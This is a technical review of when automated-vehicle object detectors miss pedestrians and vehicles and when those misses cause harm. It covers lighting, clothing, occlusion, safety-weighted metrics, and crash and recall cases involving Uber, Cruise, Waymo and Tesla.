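The five mechanisms describe where a detector loses an object. Something in the scene usually sets them off, and safety engineers call this a triggering condition.

Darkness is one of the better-measured conditions. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on street images and found that the average miss rate for adults rose from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night. At night, the four general-purpose detectors missed 7% to 19% of adults, while the four built for pedestrians missed 50% to 73%. Some of the night images come from different collections than the day images, so darkness may not explain the whole increase. In Miller and colleagues' tests, low-light photographots produced about the same miss rates as COCO, but those photographs contain only 12 kinds of object.

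Track tests measure the effect on complete cars. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers four models from 2024 and 2025, each driven at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing at walking pace. With the dummy in ordinary clothing, the cars avoided it in 18 of 20 runs by day and 12 of 20 at night. The 2019 versions of the same models hit it in all 16 night runs.

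Only three of the eight night collisions look like missed objects, because in those the car neither warned nor braked, just as it would on an empty road. In the other five, it braked but still hit the dummy, which is more consistent with late detection or late braking.

The evidence on glare is weaker. In *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, Smajić (2022) examined 21 factors that might impair six detectors and confirmed 16, including fog, time of day and distance, but not lens flare. However, he judged the factors by reading correlation graphs, and the images with flare were computer-generated. A low sun shining into a real lens could have a larger effect.

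### Reflective clothing

Clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see can make a car less likely to brake for them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US crash-testing organisation, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards a dummy crossing in the dark. According to the institute's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it once.

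When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed, even with 20 lux of light on the crosswalk, the level federal guidance recommends. When the dummy wore plain black under the same light, the Honda slowed by 39% and the Mazda by 84%. The Honda never slowed for a reflective jacket, but on an unlit road the Mazda slowed more for the jacket (53%) than for black clothing (30%).

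AAA repeated its night tests with the dummy in a high-visibility shirt and trousers like those road workers wear. The Honda Accord, which had responded to the dummy in three of five runs in ordinary clothing, did not respond in any of the high-visibility runs. The Toyota Camry avoided the dummy every time in both outfits. The Tesla Model 3 improved from avoiding it in four runs to five, and the Chevrolet Malibu from one to three. The four cars' total of avoided collisions barely changed, from 12 to 13, so the total alone would not show that the Accord had stopped responding. Five runs per outfit is a small sample, but the IIHS result for another Honda makes chance a less likely explanation.

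Both organisations measured speed and braking, not the detector's output. A car that does not slow may have missed the dummy, but the fault could also lie in a later stage. IIHS acknowledges that the reason is unclear.

### Distance, hidden limbs and posture

A distant object covers few pixels, which gives the classifier little information. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) presents a detector designed for tiny objects in drone photographs. Its additions reduced the average precision lost to missed objects from 12.3 to 10.2 points. Missed objects still reduced average precision more than false alarms on background, which accounted for 6.4 points.

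Smajić found that partial occlusion has one of the strongest effects on whether a network misses an object, along with a weak outline against the background and an unusual ratio of width to height. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* measures the effect of occlusion for individual body parts, using 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.25, Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of all pedestrians. Its miss rate was 6.4 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. For the left ear, the difference was 2.4 points. MGAN, a weaker detector, missed 41.9% of pedestrians overall, and its miss rate was 31.8 points higher when the left ankle was hidden.

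Across the detectors, hidden lower-body joints raised the miss rate more than hidden joints in the upper body or head. This puts people stepping out from behind a parked car at greater risk of being missed, because the car tends to hide their legs. The figures do not isolate the effect of a single joint, since a car that hides someone's ankle often hides the knee as well.

The detectors also missed people more often when they had parallel legs or straight elbows, or were seen from the side. People crossing the road in front of a car are usually seen from the side, so this weakness affects the people most at risk. A shortage of training examples cannot be the whole explanation, because about three-quarters of the pedestrians in the dataset had straight elbows, and the detectors still missed them more often than people with bent elbows.

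### Children and other groups of people

Detectors miss children more often than adults. Li and colleagues labelled 20,115 pedestrians by apparent age, all at least 50 pixels tall and with little or no occlusion. On average, the eight detectors tested missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. Faster R-CNN, which was among the best at detecting adults, missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults. The difference between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

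Only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children, and the night-time dataset contained just 68 children, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But there is good evidence that detectors miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found this in all 24 of the best-performing methods at the time.

Size probably explains part of the gap, since children produce smaller boxes, which detectors tend to miss. Li and colleagues did not compare children with adults whose boxes were equally small, so their results do not show how much of the gap size explains. The 2019 study suggests two further causes. Children appear less often in street images, partly because they are at school during working hours, and they move in more varied ways, such as running or bending down to pick things up. Engineers need to know the cause because more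 images of children would help with rarity, whereas a sharper camera would help with size.

Miss rates differed little by gender during the day. At night, the eight detectors missed an average of 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them.

Studies disagree on whether detectors miss people with darker skin more often. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average, though three general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people 2 to 4 percentage points more often. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* cites earlier work that found higher miss rates for people with darker skin. Li and colleagues' result is not conclusive because they had skin-tone labels for only one dataset, with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians.

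### Objects outside the target list

Miller and colleagues' procedure starts from an annotated object of a target class, so it does not cover deer if deer are not a target class. The classifier in a conventional detector can score a deer only as background or as a target class such as "dog". For a self-driving car, "dog" is usually the better result, because it gives the planner an obstacle.

ISO 21448, the international standard on road-vehicle hazards that arise without any part being broken, gives the example of a person on a skateboard, which Gu and colleagues recount. Detection algorithms ignore the skateboarder, who moves faster than the walking pedestrians in the training data. A detector that processes single images has no information about speed, so this kind of miss would have to arise in a component that follows objects over time. Testing the detector on photographs would not reveal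 it.

Whether the list includes the skateboarder depends on what its writers meant by "pedestrian". A longer list would help, but Gu and colleagues consider it impossible to specify every combination of pedestrian and situation in advance. A car may even meet pedestrians on a motorway, where walking is illegal.

People also cause misses on purpose, for instance by concealing a weapon in luggage.

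## When a missed object leads to harm

A benchmark counts each missed object as one false negative, whether or not the miss changes how the car drives. If a car is driving forwards and its detector misses a vehicle parked 10 m behind it, the miss has no effect because the planner would have chosen the same path and speed anyway. If the detector misses a pedestrian standing in the lane ahead, the planner keeps the car moving towards her.

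Whether a missed object leads to harm depends on relevance, duration and timing. An object is relevant if detecting it would have changed what the car did. Duration is how long the detector keeps missing the object, and timing is whether the misses happen before or after the last moment the car can still respond.

### Relevance

An object's relevance depends on the car's manoeuvre. A parked vehicle behind the car matters once the car reverses. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) therefore looks for hazards in combinations of a driving scenario and a detector's behaviour. The method uses a driving simulator to search for the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations. The paper treats this boundary as probabilistic because the simulator moves its pedestrians at random, so the same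 combination can end differently in two runs.

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) builds the same idea into a statistical model. In its simplest version, an accident happens only if a road hazard and a failure of the car's system coincide. The frequency of hazards comes from drone recordings of German motorways, where a situation counted as hazardous if two cars could collide within five seconds under fairly mild assumptions about braking and acceleration. In the model, about 18 seconds pass between hazards on average, and each hazard lasts about four seconds. A car therefore spends roughly a fifth of its time in situations where missing a vehicle could lead to an accident, and misses during the rest of the drive do no harm.

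### How long a car can afford to miss a pedestrian

Take a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a pedestrian who is standing in its lane 40 m ahead. After the first detection, the system needs 0.5 s before the brakes act, and the car then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is:

- Stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*) = 6.9 m + 13.8 m = 20.7 m

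The car can travel the other 19.3 m before it has to respond:

- Time to spare = (40 m − 20.7 m) / 13.9 m/s = 1.4 s

At ten frames a second, the detector can miss the pedestrian in the first 13 frames at no cost, provided that it detects her in the next one. After that, every further delay means a collision. If the detection comes *t*ₗ seconds after the last safe moment, the car hits her at this speed:

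- Impact speed = √(2 × *a* × *v* × *t*ₗ)

For a miss that lasts 0.5 s too long, this gives √(2 × 7 × 13.9 × 0.5) = 9.9 m/s, or about 35 km/h.

| Detection after the last safe moment | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s (one frame) | 16 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 22 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 35 km/h |
| 1.0 s or more | 50 km/h |

The first tenth of a second of delay makes the largest difference, because a car that brakes steadily loses most of its speed in the last few metres. If the delay is about one second or longer, the car reaches the pedestrian before the brakes act.

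The figure of 13 frames that the car can safely miss depends heavily on the assumptions. At 30 km/h, the car has 3.7 s to spare over the same 40 m, but at 70 km/h it has less than 0.2 s, enough for a single missed frame. Grip matters as much as speed. Feifel and colleagues allow 11.8 m for braking from 30 km/h on a road with poor grip, a deceleration of about 2.9 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 39.7 m to stop, so it could not stop in time if it missed the pedestrian in even one frame.

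If she steps out only 15 m ahead, a car with a perfect detector still hits her at 32 km/h on the dry road. One missed frame raises the impact speed to 36 km/h. The same run of misses can therefore be harmless at 40 m and make an injury worse at 15 m, and a miss rate that ignores distance and speed doesn't capture the difference. These figures don't show how likely a detector is to miss someone in 13 consecutive frames.

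The 2022 model by Popov and colleagues assigns each overlooked hazard a fixed probability of ending in an accident, however long the car overlooks it. The accident probability therefore hardly changed when they varied the average time from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds. This result is not evidence that duration is unimportant.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version of the model that separates driving conditions. When the perception system was equally likely to overlook a hazard in every condition, failures during fast driving between intersections contributed most to serious accidents, followed by failures during fast driving at intersections. The model counts every accident above 15 m/s (54 km/h) as serious and every slower one as minor. That threshold comes from collisions between cars, so the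 model would understate the harm to a pedestrian hit at 35 km/h.

### How a tracker bridges a gap and what it loses in a reset

The stopping example assumes the car responds as soon as the detector finds the pedestrian, but the tracker can shorten or lengthen the effect of a miss.

Suppose the car is following another vehicle 30 m ahead and closing at 5 m/s. If the detector misses that vehicle for three frames at ten frames a second, the tracker can use its last known position and speed to predict distances of 29.5 m, 29 m and 28.5 m. When the detector reports a vehicle at 28 m in the next frame, the tracker treats it as the same vehicle because the position fits the prediction. It keeps its speed estimate, and the vehicle stays on the list sent to the planner throughout.

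The prediction gets worse the longer the detector misses the object. If the vehicle ahead starts braking at 6 m/s² just as the detector loses it, the predicted position is about 0.5 m too far away after 0.4 s and 3 m too far away after one second. The tracker also drops the object after a set number of misses, because it would otherwise keep reporting vehicles that have turned off the road.

If the vehicle reappears after that, the tracker starts a new track without any motion history. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that calculates an object's speed from its positions in the last two frames, so a new track has no speed until the second detection. The estimate is also sensitive to noise. At the lidar's 20 frames a second, a position error of 0.1 m changes the calculated speed by 2 m/s. To keep out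 false alarms, the system passes a track to the planner only once it has lasted four consecutive frames.

A tracker that reports an object only after several detections in a row can turn scattered misses into one long miss. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every fourth frame, its miss rate per image is 25%, but a tracker that requires four detections in a row never reports her.

### Injected misses and false alarms in a simulator

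Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, measured how such errors affect two simple controllers. They altered the detector's output in a simulation, for instance by deleting a real vehicle or adding a nonexistent one, rather than attacking a lidar. Their results are therefore relevant to any miss of the same kind and duration, whatever its cause.

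One controller is an automatic emergency brake that brakes hard when the time to collision (the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead divided by the closing speed) falls below 1.2 s. The other is an adaptive cruise control that keeps a gap of at least 1.8 s to the vehicle in front. Both receive only the car's own state and the estimated positions and relative speeds of objects. The tracker links detections by proximity and overlap.

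When the researchers deleted the lead vehicle for more than 0.4 s during motorway driving, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate. Braking started 0.6 s late on average. In stop-and-go traffic, the car had fewer collisions but came within 1 m of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without injected errors.

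A gap of 0.4 s is much shorter than the 1.4 s to spare in the pedestrian example. The difference arises because the controller brakes only at the last moment, which leaves almost no time for missed frames. If it brakes at 6 m/s² starting 1.2 s before the predicted collision, it can remove at most 14.4 m/s (52 km/h) of closing speed. Braking 0.6 s later halves that to 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

Smaller errors also affected braking. When the reported distance was 20% too long, the car started braking on the motorway 0.5 s late on average. When detections flickered from frame to frame, the car alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

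False alarms mainly caused unnecessary braking. A phantom vehicle triggered the emergency brake in 41.8% of motorway runs, and most of these phantoms lasted less than 0.3 s. Ganiuly and colleagues report no collisions with phantom obstacles, which do not physically exist. They describe the risk of another vehicle hitting the braking car from behind as significant, but do not report how often this happened.

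These percentages are weak evidence about real cars. The study does not name its simulator, and the controllers are deliberately simple. Some figures are also hard to reconcile. In the runs without injected errors, the time to collision never fell below 1.6 s, yet an emergency brake with a threshold of 1.2 s intervened in 6.1% of those runs. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers, because any controller that needs an object's speed will respond late if a reset has erased the speed estimate.

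### Why average precision hides these differences

Researchers usually rank detectors by average precision. With *P*ₙ and *R*ₙ as the precision and recall at confidence threshold *n*, the formula is:

- Average precision = Σ (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) × *P*ₙ

Average precision weights each precision value by the recall gained at that threshold. Recall counts every object equally, so missing a parked vehicle behind the car lowers it as much as missing a pedestrian ahead. As *EPSM* (2025) notes, such metrics also ignore an object's speed and type.

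The count also doesn't show whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. Suppose ten pedestrians each appear in 30 frames, for 300 appearances in total. One detector misses each pedestrian in three scattered frames, while another misses one pedestrian in all 30 frames and detects the other nine every time. Both miss 30 of 300 and have a recall of 0.9. A tracker could fill in the first detector's misses from nearby frames, but it would have no detections of the pedestrian the second detector misses, and the car could hit that person.

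### Weighting objects by how critical they are

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a criticality between 0 and 1. It combines the object's current distance from the car, how close the object will pass if both keep their present velocity, and how soon that will happen. Each of these values *x* has a limit *Z* that the evaluator chooses, and it produces a score:

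- Score = 1 − (*x* / *Z*)², or 0 if *x* is greater than *Z*

The three scores, *κ*d for distance, *κ*r for the closest approach and *κ*t for time, then give the object's criticality:

- *κ* = 1 − (1 − *κ*d)(1 − *κ*r)(1 − *κ*t)

With a distance limit of 50 m, a pedestrian 40 m ahead has a distance score of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, but the car is heading straight for her, so *κ*r is 1 and her criticality is also 1. A vehicle parked 40 m behind has the same distance score, but its other two scores are 0 because the car is moving away from it, so its criticality is 0.36.

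Safety-weighted recall adds up the criticality of objects instead of counting them. The numerator is the total criticality of the objects the detector found, calculated from its estimates of their position and speed. The denominator is the total true criticality of all real objects. If the detector's estimates are exact and the scene contains only these two objects, a detector that misses the parked vehicle scores 1 / 1.36 = 0.74, and one that misses the pedestrian scores 0.36 / 1.36 = 0.26. Ordinary recall is 0.5 for both.

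A matching version of precision gives more weight to false alarms that appear close to the car or on a collision course. Ceccarelli and Montecchi call this reliability-weighted precision because such false alarms interrupt the journey. Combining the two measures over all thresholds gives a critical average precision.

Nine detectors were tested on nuScenes, a set of recorded street scenes, with 1,500 combinations of limits. When a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the real car to count, the detectors' ranking differed from their ranking by average precision for 567 of the combinations. When detections within 4 m counted, it differed for 1,425.

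The weights do not always match the danger. A vehicle parked 10 m behind the car has a distance score, and therefore a criticality, of 0.96, although the car is driving away from it. A vehicle 25 m ahead travelling at exactly the car's speed might suddenly brake, but its criticality is only 0.75 because the formula sets the other two scores to 0 when the speeds are equal. A detector can also offset a miss by reporting other objects as closer than they are, which raises the numerator. The evaluator therefore has to choose the limits carefully and check the detector's position errors separately.

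Other metrics focus on position or time. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) treats a detection as unsafe if it places the object's nearest surface too far beyond its true position. The safety score in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) accounts for detection time, which a score calculated separately for each frame cannot do.

### Comparing the planner's decisions

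Another approach is to run a planner twice, once with the annotated objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a network to predict a probability for each position the car might occupy over the next four seconds. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

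- PKL = Σ *D*(*p* with the real objects ‖ *p* with the detected objects)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution, *q*, departs from another, *p*. For a list of possible outcomes, it is the sum of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*) over the list.

In a simplified case, the planner has two options, stopping and driving on. It gives stopping a probability of 0.9 when the pedestrian is in the list of detected objects and 0.1 when she is missing. The KL divergence between the two plans is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.76. Leaving out a parked vehicle behind the car does not change the probabilities, so the divergence is 0. The designer of the metric doesn't have to choose weights for distance or speed, because the planner has learned which objects matter.

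Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of detection error sets that PKL and the official nuScenes score ranked differently, and asked which set was more dangerous. The workers' answers matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. Some of their comments suggest that they misunderstood the task, so this is only modest support for PKL.

PKL measures how much a plan changes, not how much harm the change would do. If a phantom pedestrian raises the probability of stopping from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is again 1.76. An unnecessary stop and a failure to stop for a person can therefore receive the same score.

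### Whether the new metrics predict collisions

A safety metric is useful if detectors that score well on it cause fewer crashes. To test this, Schreier and colleagues put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car, drove 36 routes with each, and calculated how strongly each metric correlated with the number of collisions. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar comparison for their own metric in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*. This metric adds a check to the nuScenes score for whether each reported box covers the object as seen from the car and is no further away than the object.

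| Metric | Correlation with collisions | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.90 | Schreier and colleagues |
| Average precision weighted towards near objects | 0.96 | Schreier and colleagues |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.77 | Schreier and colleagues |
| Average precision | 0.70 | Liao and colleagues |
| nuScenes score | 0.81 | Liao and colleagues |
| nuScenes score with the added check | 0.93 | Liao and colleagues |

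Average precision predicts collisions fairly well across detectors of very different quality, because a better detector tends to find more of everything, including the objects in front of the car. In the study by Schreier and colleagues, half of the 16 detectors were versions from halfway through training, which probably strengthened the correlation. Average precision is less useful for choosing between two good detectors that miss different objects.

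Weighting by distance or position improved the prediction in both studies, while comparing planned paths made it worse. But the path comparison was simpler than PKL, and the study used only one planner. Both studies took place in simulation, and Liao and colleagues designed the metric that performed best in theirs. They also used a related measure in training to penalise errors on the near side of an object more heavily, which reduced a driving network's collision rate by nearly 30%. This suggests that such measures can help improve a system as well as rank detectors.

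### Perception error models

A perception error model lets engineers study misses without running a detector. In an ordinary simulation, software generates camera or lidar data and the detector processes it, which takes a lot of computing time. An error model instead takes the true list of objects and returns the list the detector would probably have produced, with some objects missing, displaced or added. The planner then uses that list to drive, and the engineers count collisions.

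A model of a detector's errors has to reproduce their pattern as well as their number. Distant and partly hidden objects should go missing more often than near ones in full view. Misses also have to persist across frames, because a model that drew each miss independently would rarely produce the long gaps in detection that cause collisions. Some models therefore switch between hidden states in which misses are rare or frequent, with probabilities estimated from a real detector's errors.

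Ganiuly and colleagues used a simple version of this method, in which they set the errors themselves. Their results show what would happen if a lead vehicle went undetected for 0.4 s, but not how often this occurs. A model fitted to recorded errors can also show how often errors occur, but only in conditions that were recorded. If the recordings include no one in reflective clothing at night, the model will not reproduce the misses that such clothing causes.

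### Are misses worse than false alarms?

The usual argument is that a miss can lead the car to hit someone, while a false alarm only makes it slow down unnecessarily. Ceccarelli and Montecchi make the same distinction in their measures, treating misses as a safety problem and false alarms as a reliability problem.

In their 2022 model, Popov and colleagues assumed that a false alarm leads to an accident at most once in 100,000 cases, and that a hazard detected late does so at least once in 10,000. When the car overlooked one hazard in 10,000, the probability of an accident over 9,100 hours of driving rose from zero to almost 2%, while adding false alarms barely changed it. Because the model assumes that misses are more dangerous, it cannot test whether they are. Even with these values, ten false alarms could carry as much risk as one miss, so the comparison also depends on how often each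 occurs.

Philion and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the usual ranking of misses as worse than false alarms. When they applied PKL to a leading detector of the time, most of the worst-scoring errors included false alarms close to the car. In the worst case, a phantom object made the truck in front appear to be moving backwards, and the planner expected the car to stop. False alarms can therefore disrupt a plan as much as misses do, but PKL does not measure injuries.

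A sudden stop can cause a crash. When two cars travelling at the same speed brake equally hard to a standstill, the one behind avoids a collision only if its following gap, measured in seconds, is longer than its driver's reaction time. A driver who follows 1.2 s behind and needs 1.5 s to react will hit the car in front.

The best-known real case is "phantom braking" in Tesla cars, which slowed on the motorway with nothing ahead of them. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into 695,000 vehicles in 2022 and closed it in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) adds that the regulator had about 300 complaints when it began and found no significant risk of rear-end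 collisions. After software updates, reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the investigation closed.

These false alarms were mild. According to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026), drivers reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h), and none of the cars stopped completely. Driver-assistance functions such as cruise control caused the braking, not the automatic emergency brake. Hundreds of false alarms can therefore occur with little demonstrated harm, but this case doesn't show that a full emergency stop at motorway speed would be equally harmless.

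False alarms can also cause harm indirectly, because measures that reduce them make misses longer or more frequent. When Ganiuly and colleagues required an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the emergency brake could activate, false emergency braking fell by 63.7%. At ten frames a second, the same rule delays the response to a real pedestrian by 0.2 s. In the stopping example, the delay does no harm if the system detects the pedestrian early, but if it first detects her at the last safe moment, the car hits her at 22 km/h.

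Failing to detect a pedestrian in the car's path until it is too late to avoid them is usually worse than a false alarm. Most misses, however, are of objects that would not have changed the car's behaviour, and a phantom obstacle that triggers full braking in dense traffic is more dangerous than any of these misses.

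## Accidents and recalls in which an object was missed or misread

When an automated car hits something, its software may have failed to detect the object, or it may have detected it and then responded badly. To tell these apart, investigators need to know what the sensors could register, what the system reported, what the car did and whether anything warned the driver. The cases below fall into five classes:

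- Never detected: the object was in view, but the system reported nothing there or lost track of it.
- Detected and misread: the system reported something, but got its kind, its movement or its importance wrong.
- Detected and not acted on: the system reported the object well enough, and the car carried on anyway.
- Not visible: no sensor had a usable view until it was too late to avoid a collision.
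- Undetermined: the public evidence does not settle the matter.

| Case | Class |
|---|---|
| Uber test car and pedestrian, Tempe, 2018 | Detected and misread |
| Cruise taxi and pedestrian, San Francisco, 2023 | Detected and misread |
| Waymo car and utility pole, Phoenix, 2024 | Detected and misread |
| Tesla cars in glare, fog and dust | Never detected or lost in some crashes, undetermined in others |
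| Waymo cars and closed ramps, Phoenix, 2026 | Probably never detected |
| Waymo cars in closed lanes, San Francisco Bay Area, 2026 | Undetermined |
| Waymo car and floodwater, San Antonio, 2026 | Detected and not acted on |
| Waymo car and child, Santa Monica, 2026 | Not visible, by Waymo's account |
| Tesla car and patrol car, Fairfield, 2026 | Undetermined |

### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

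On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of the software's output.

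| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
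| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it tracked the woman until the crash, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and could no longer detect that she was moving, much as after a track reset. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted the usual motion for that type of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle meant travelling along its lane. It did not predict a path across the street in either case.

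A benchmark would count the pedestrian as missed throughout because the software mislabeled her, even though it had her position. A correct label might have helped only if the software had kept it. According to the NTSB, the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk if it continuously detected that person and classified them as a pedestrian. But the design made no allowance for jaywalkers, so the specification was partly at fault.

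The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the pedestrian required braking beyond Uber's limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for its rate of increase. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs about 42 m to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, when the software was still predicting a bicycle moving along the next lane.

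The software's design, rather than its perception, determined what the car did next. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software held back braking for one second in any emergency while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. The car covered almost 19 m in that second, and nothing alerted the operator when the delay began. The software then calculated that it still could not avoid the collision within its limits, and it planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

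The car may not have needed to stop completely to avoid hitting the woman. It was a Volvo with a factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber's setup switched off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and in 17 of them the brake slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real brake might have done worse.

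The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so its output was wrong without any warning. A separate check could have used the constant relabelling as a clue. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber claimed that the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This is at least compatible with the radar data, since the radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

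### San Francisco: a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. Carrier Management (2024) describes an analysis of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi detected the first collision and slowed slightly just before hitting her too. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident.

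The error that led to the recall came after the collision. The woman had fallen, and little of her except her legs was in the lidar's view. The taxi failed to locate her, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped. The taxi then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. Cruise acknowledges that it pulled forward about 20 feet (6 m), dragging her.

That mistake mattered because Cruise's cars chose what to do after a collision based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed, according to the company's recall filing, published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A car would often pull out of traffic, which is usually safer than stopping in a lane but was more dangerous with a person underneath. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, and acknowledged that the same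 thing could happen after a collision with any pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

Whether the woman was a missed object is debatable, since she was largely hidden from the lidar. "Detected and misread" describes the case better than "not visible", because the taxi had detected her moments earlier, her legs were still in view, and it had registered a collision. It therefore had enough information to allow for a person being there, which could not reasonably be expected if no sensor had ever registered her.

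Waymo issued a recall in 2024 after one of its driverless cars drove into a utility pole in Phoenix while pulling over in an alley. By Waymo's account, the software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do, and the map lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface. The car had therefore detected the pole but treated it as unimportant. Ordinary benchmark scoring would not reveal such an error because it ignores damage scores.

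### Tesla's visibility check

The most important open case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. FSD perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software called the "degradation detection system", which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026. The opening document for the analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in the preliminary evaluation. It lists nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023 and another that injured someone.

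In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the visibility check failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. From Tesla's responses, NHTSA identified more crashes in which the check did not recognise the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

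That finding is the clearest official evidence of missed objects in these cases, but NHTSA's wording links it to the further crashes rather than to all nine. The finding also combines two errors, losing track of a vehicle and never detecting it, and NHTSA has not published which error occurred in which crash.

NHTSA defines the alleged defect as the failure of the visibility check, rather than the failure to detect the vehicle ahead. This makes sense for a system with a supervising driver. Cameras will sometimes lose a vehicle in low sun, and a driver who is warned can brake. If the check also misses the glare, the driver gets no warning of either error. The check is also a detector that can produce false negatives, and glare can make it and the object detector fail at the same time.

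Tesla began developing an update to the check in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it said it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it claimed eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

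On 2 July 2026 the regulator sent Tesla a 24-part request for information, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It shows what investigators still need to know:

- For two versions of the visibility check, NHTSA asks for the counts of true and false positives and negatives, the threshold at which the check triggers, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust.
- It asks how long the check takes to recognise poor visibility, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all.
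- It asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.
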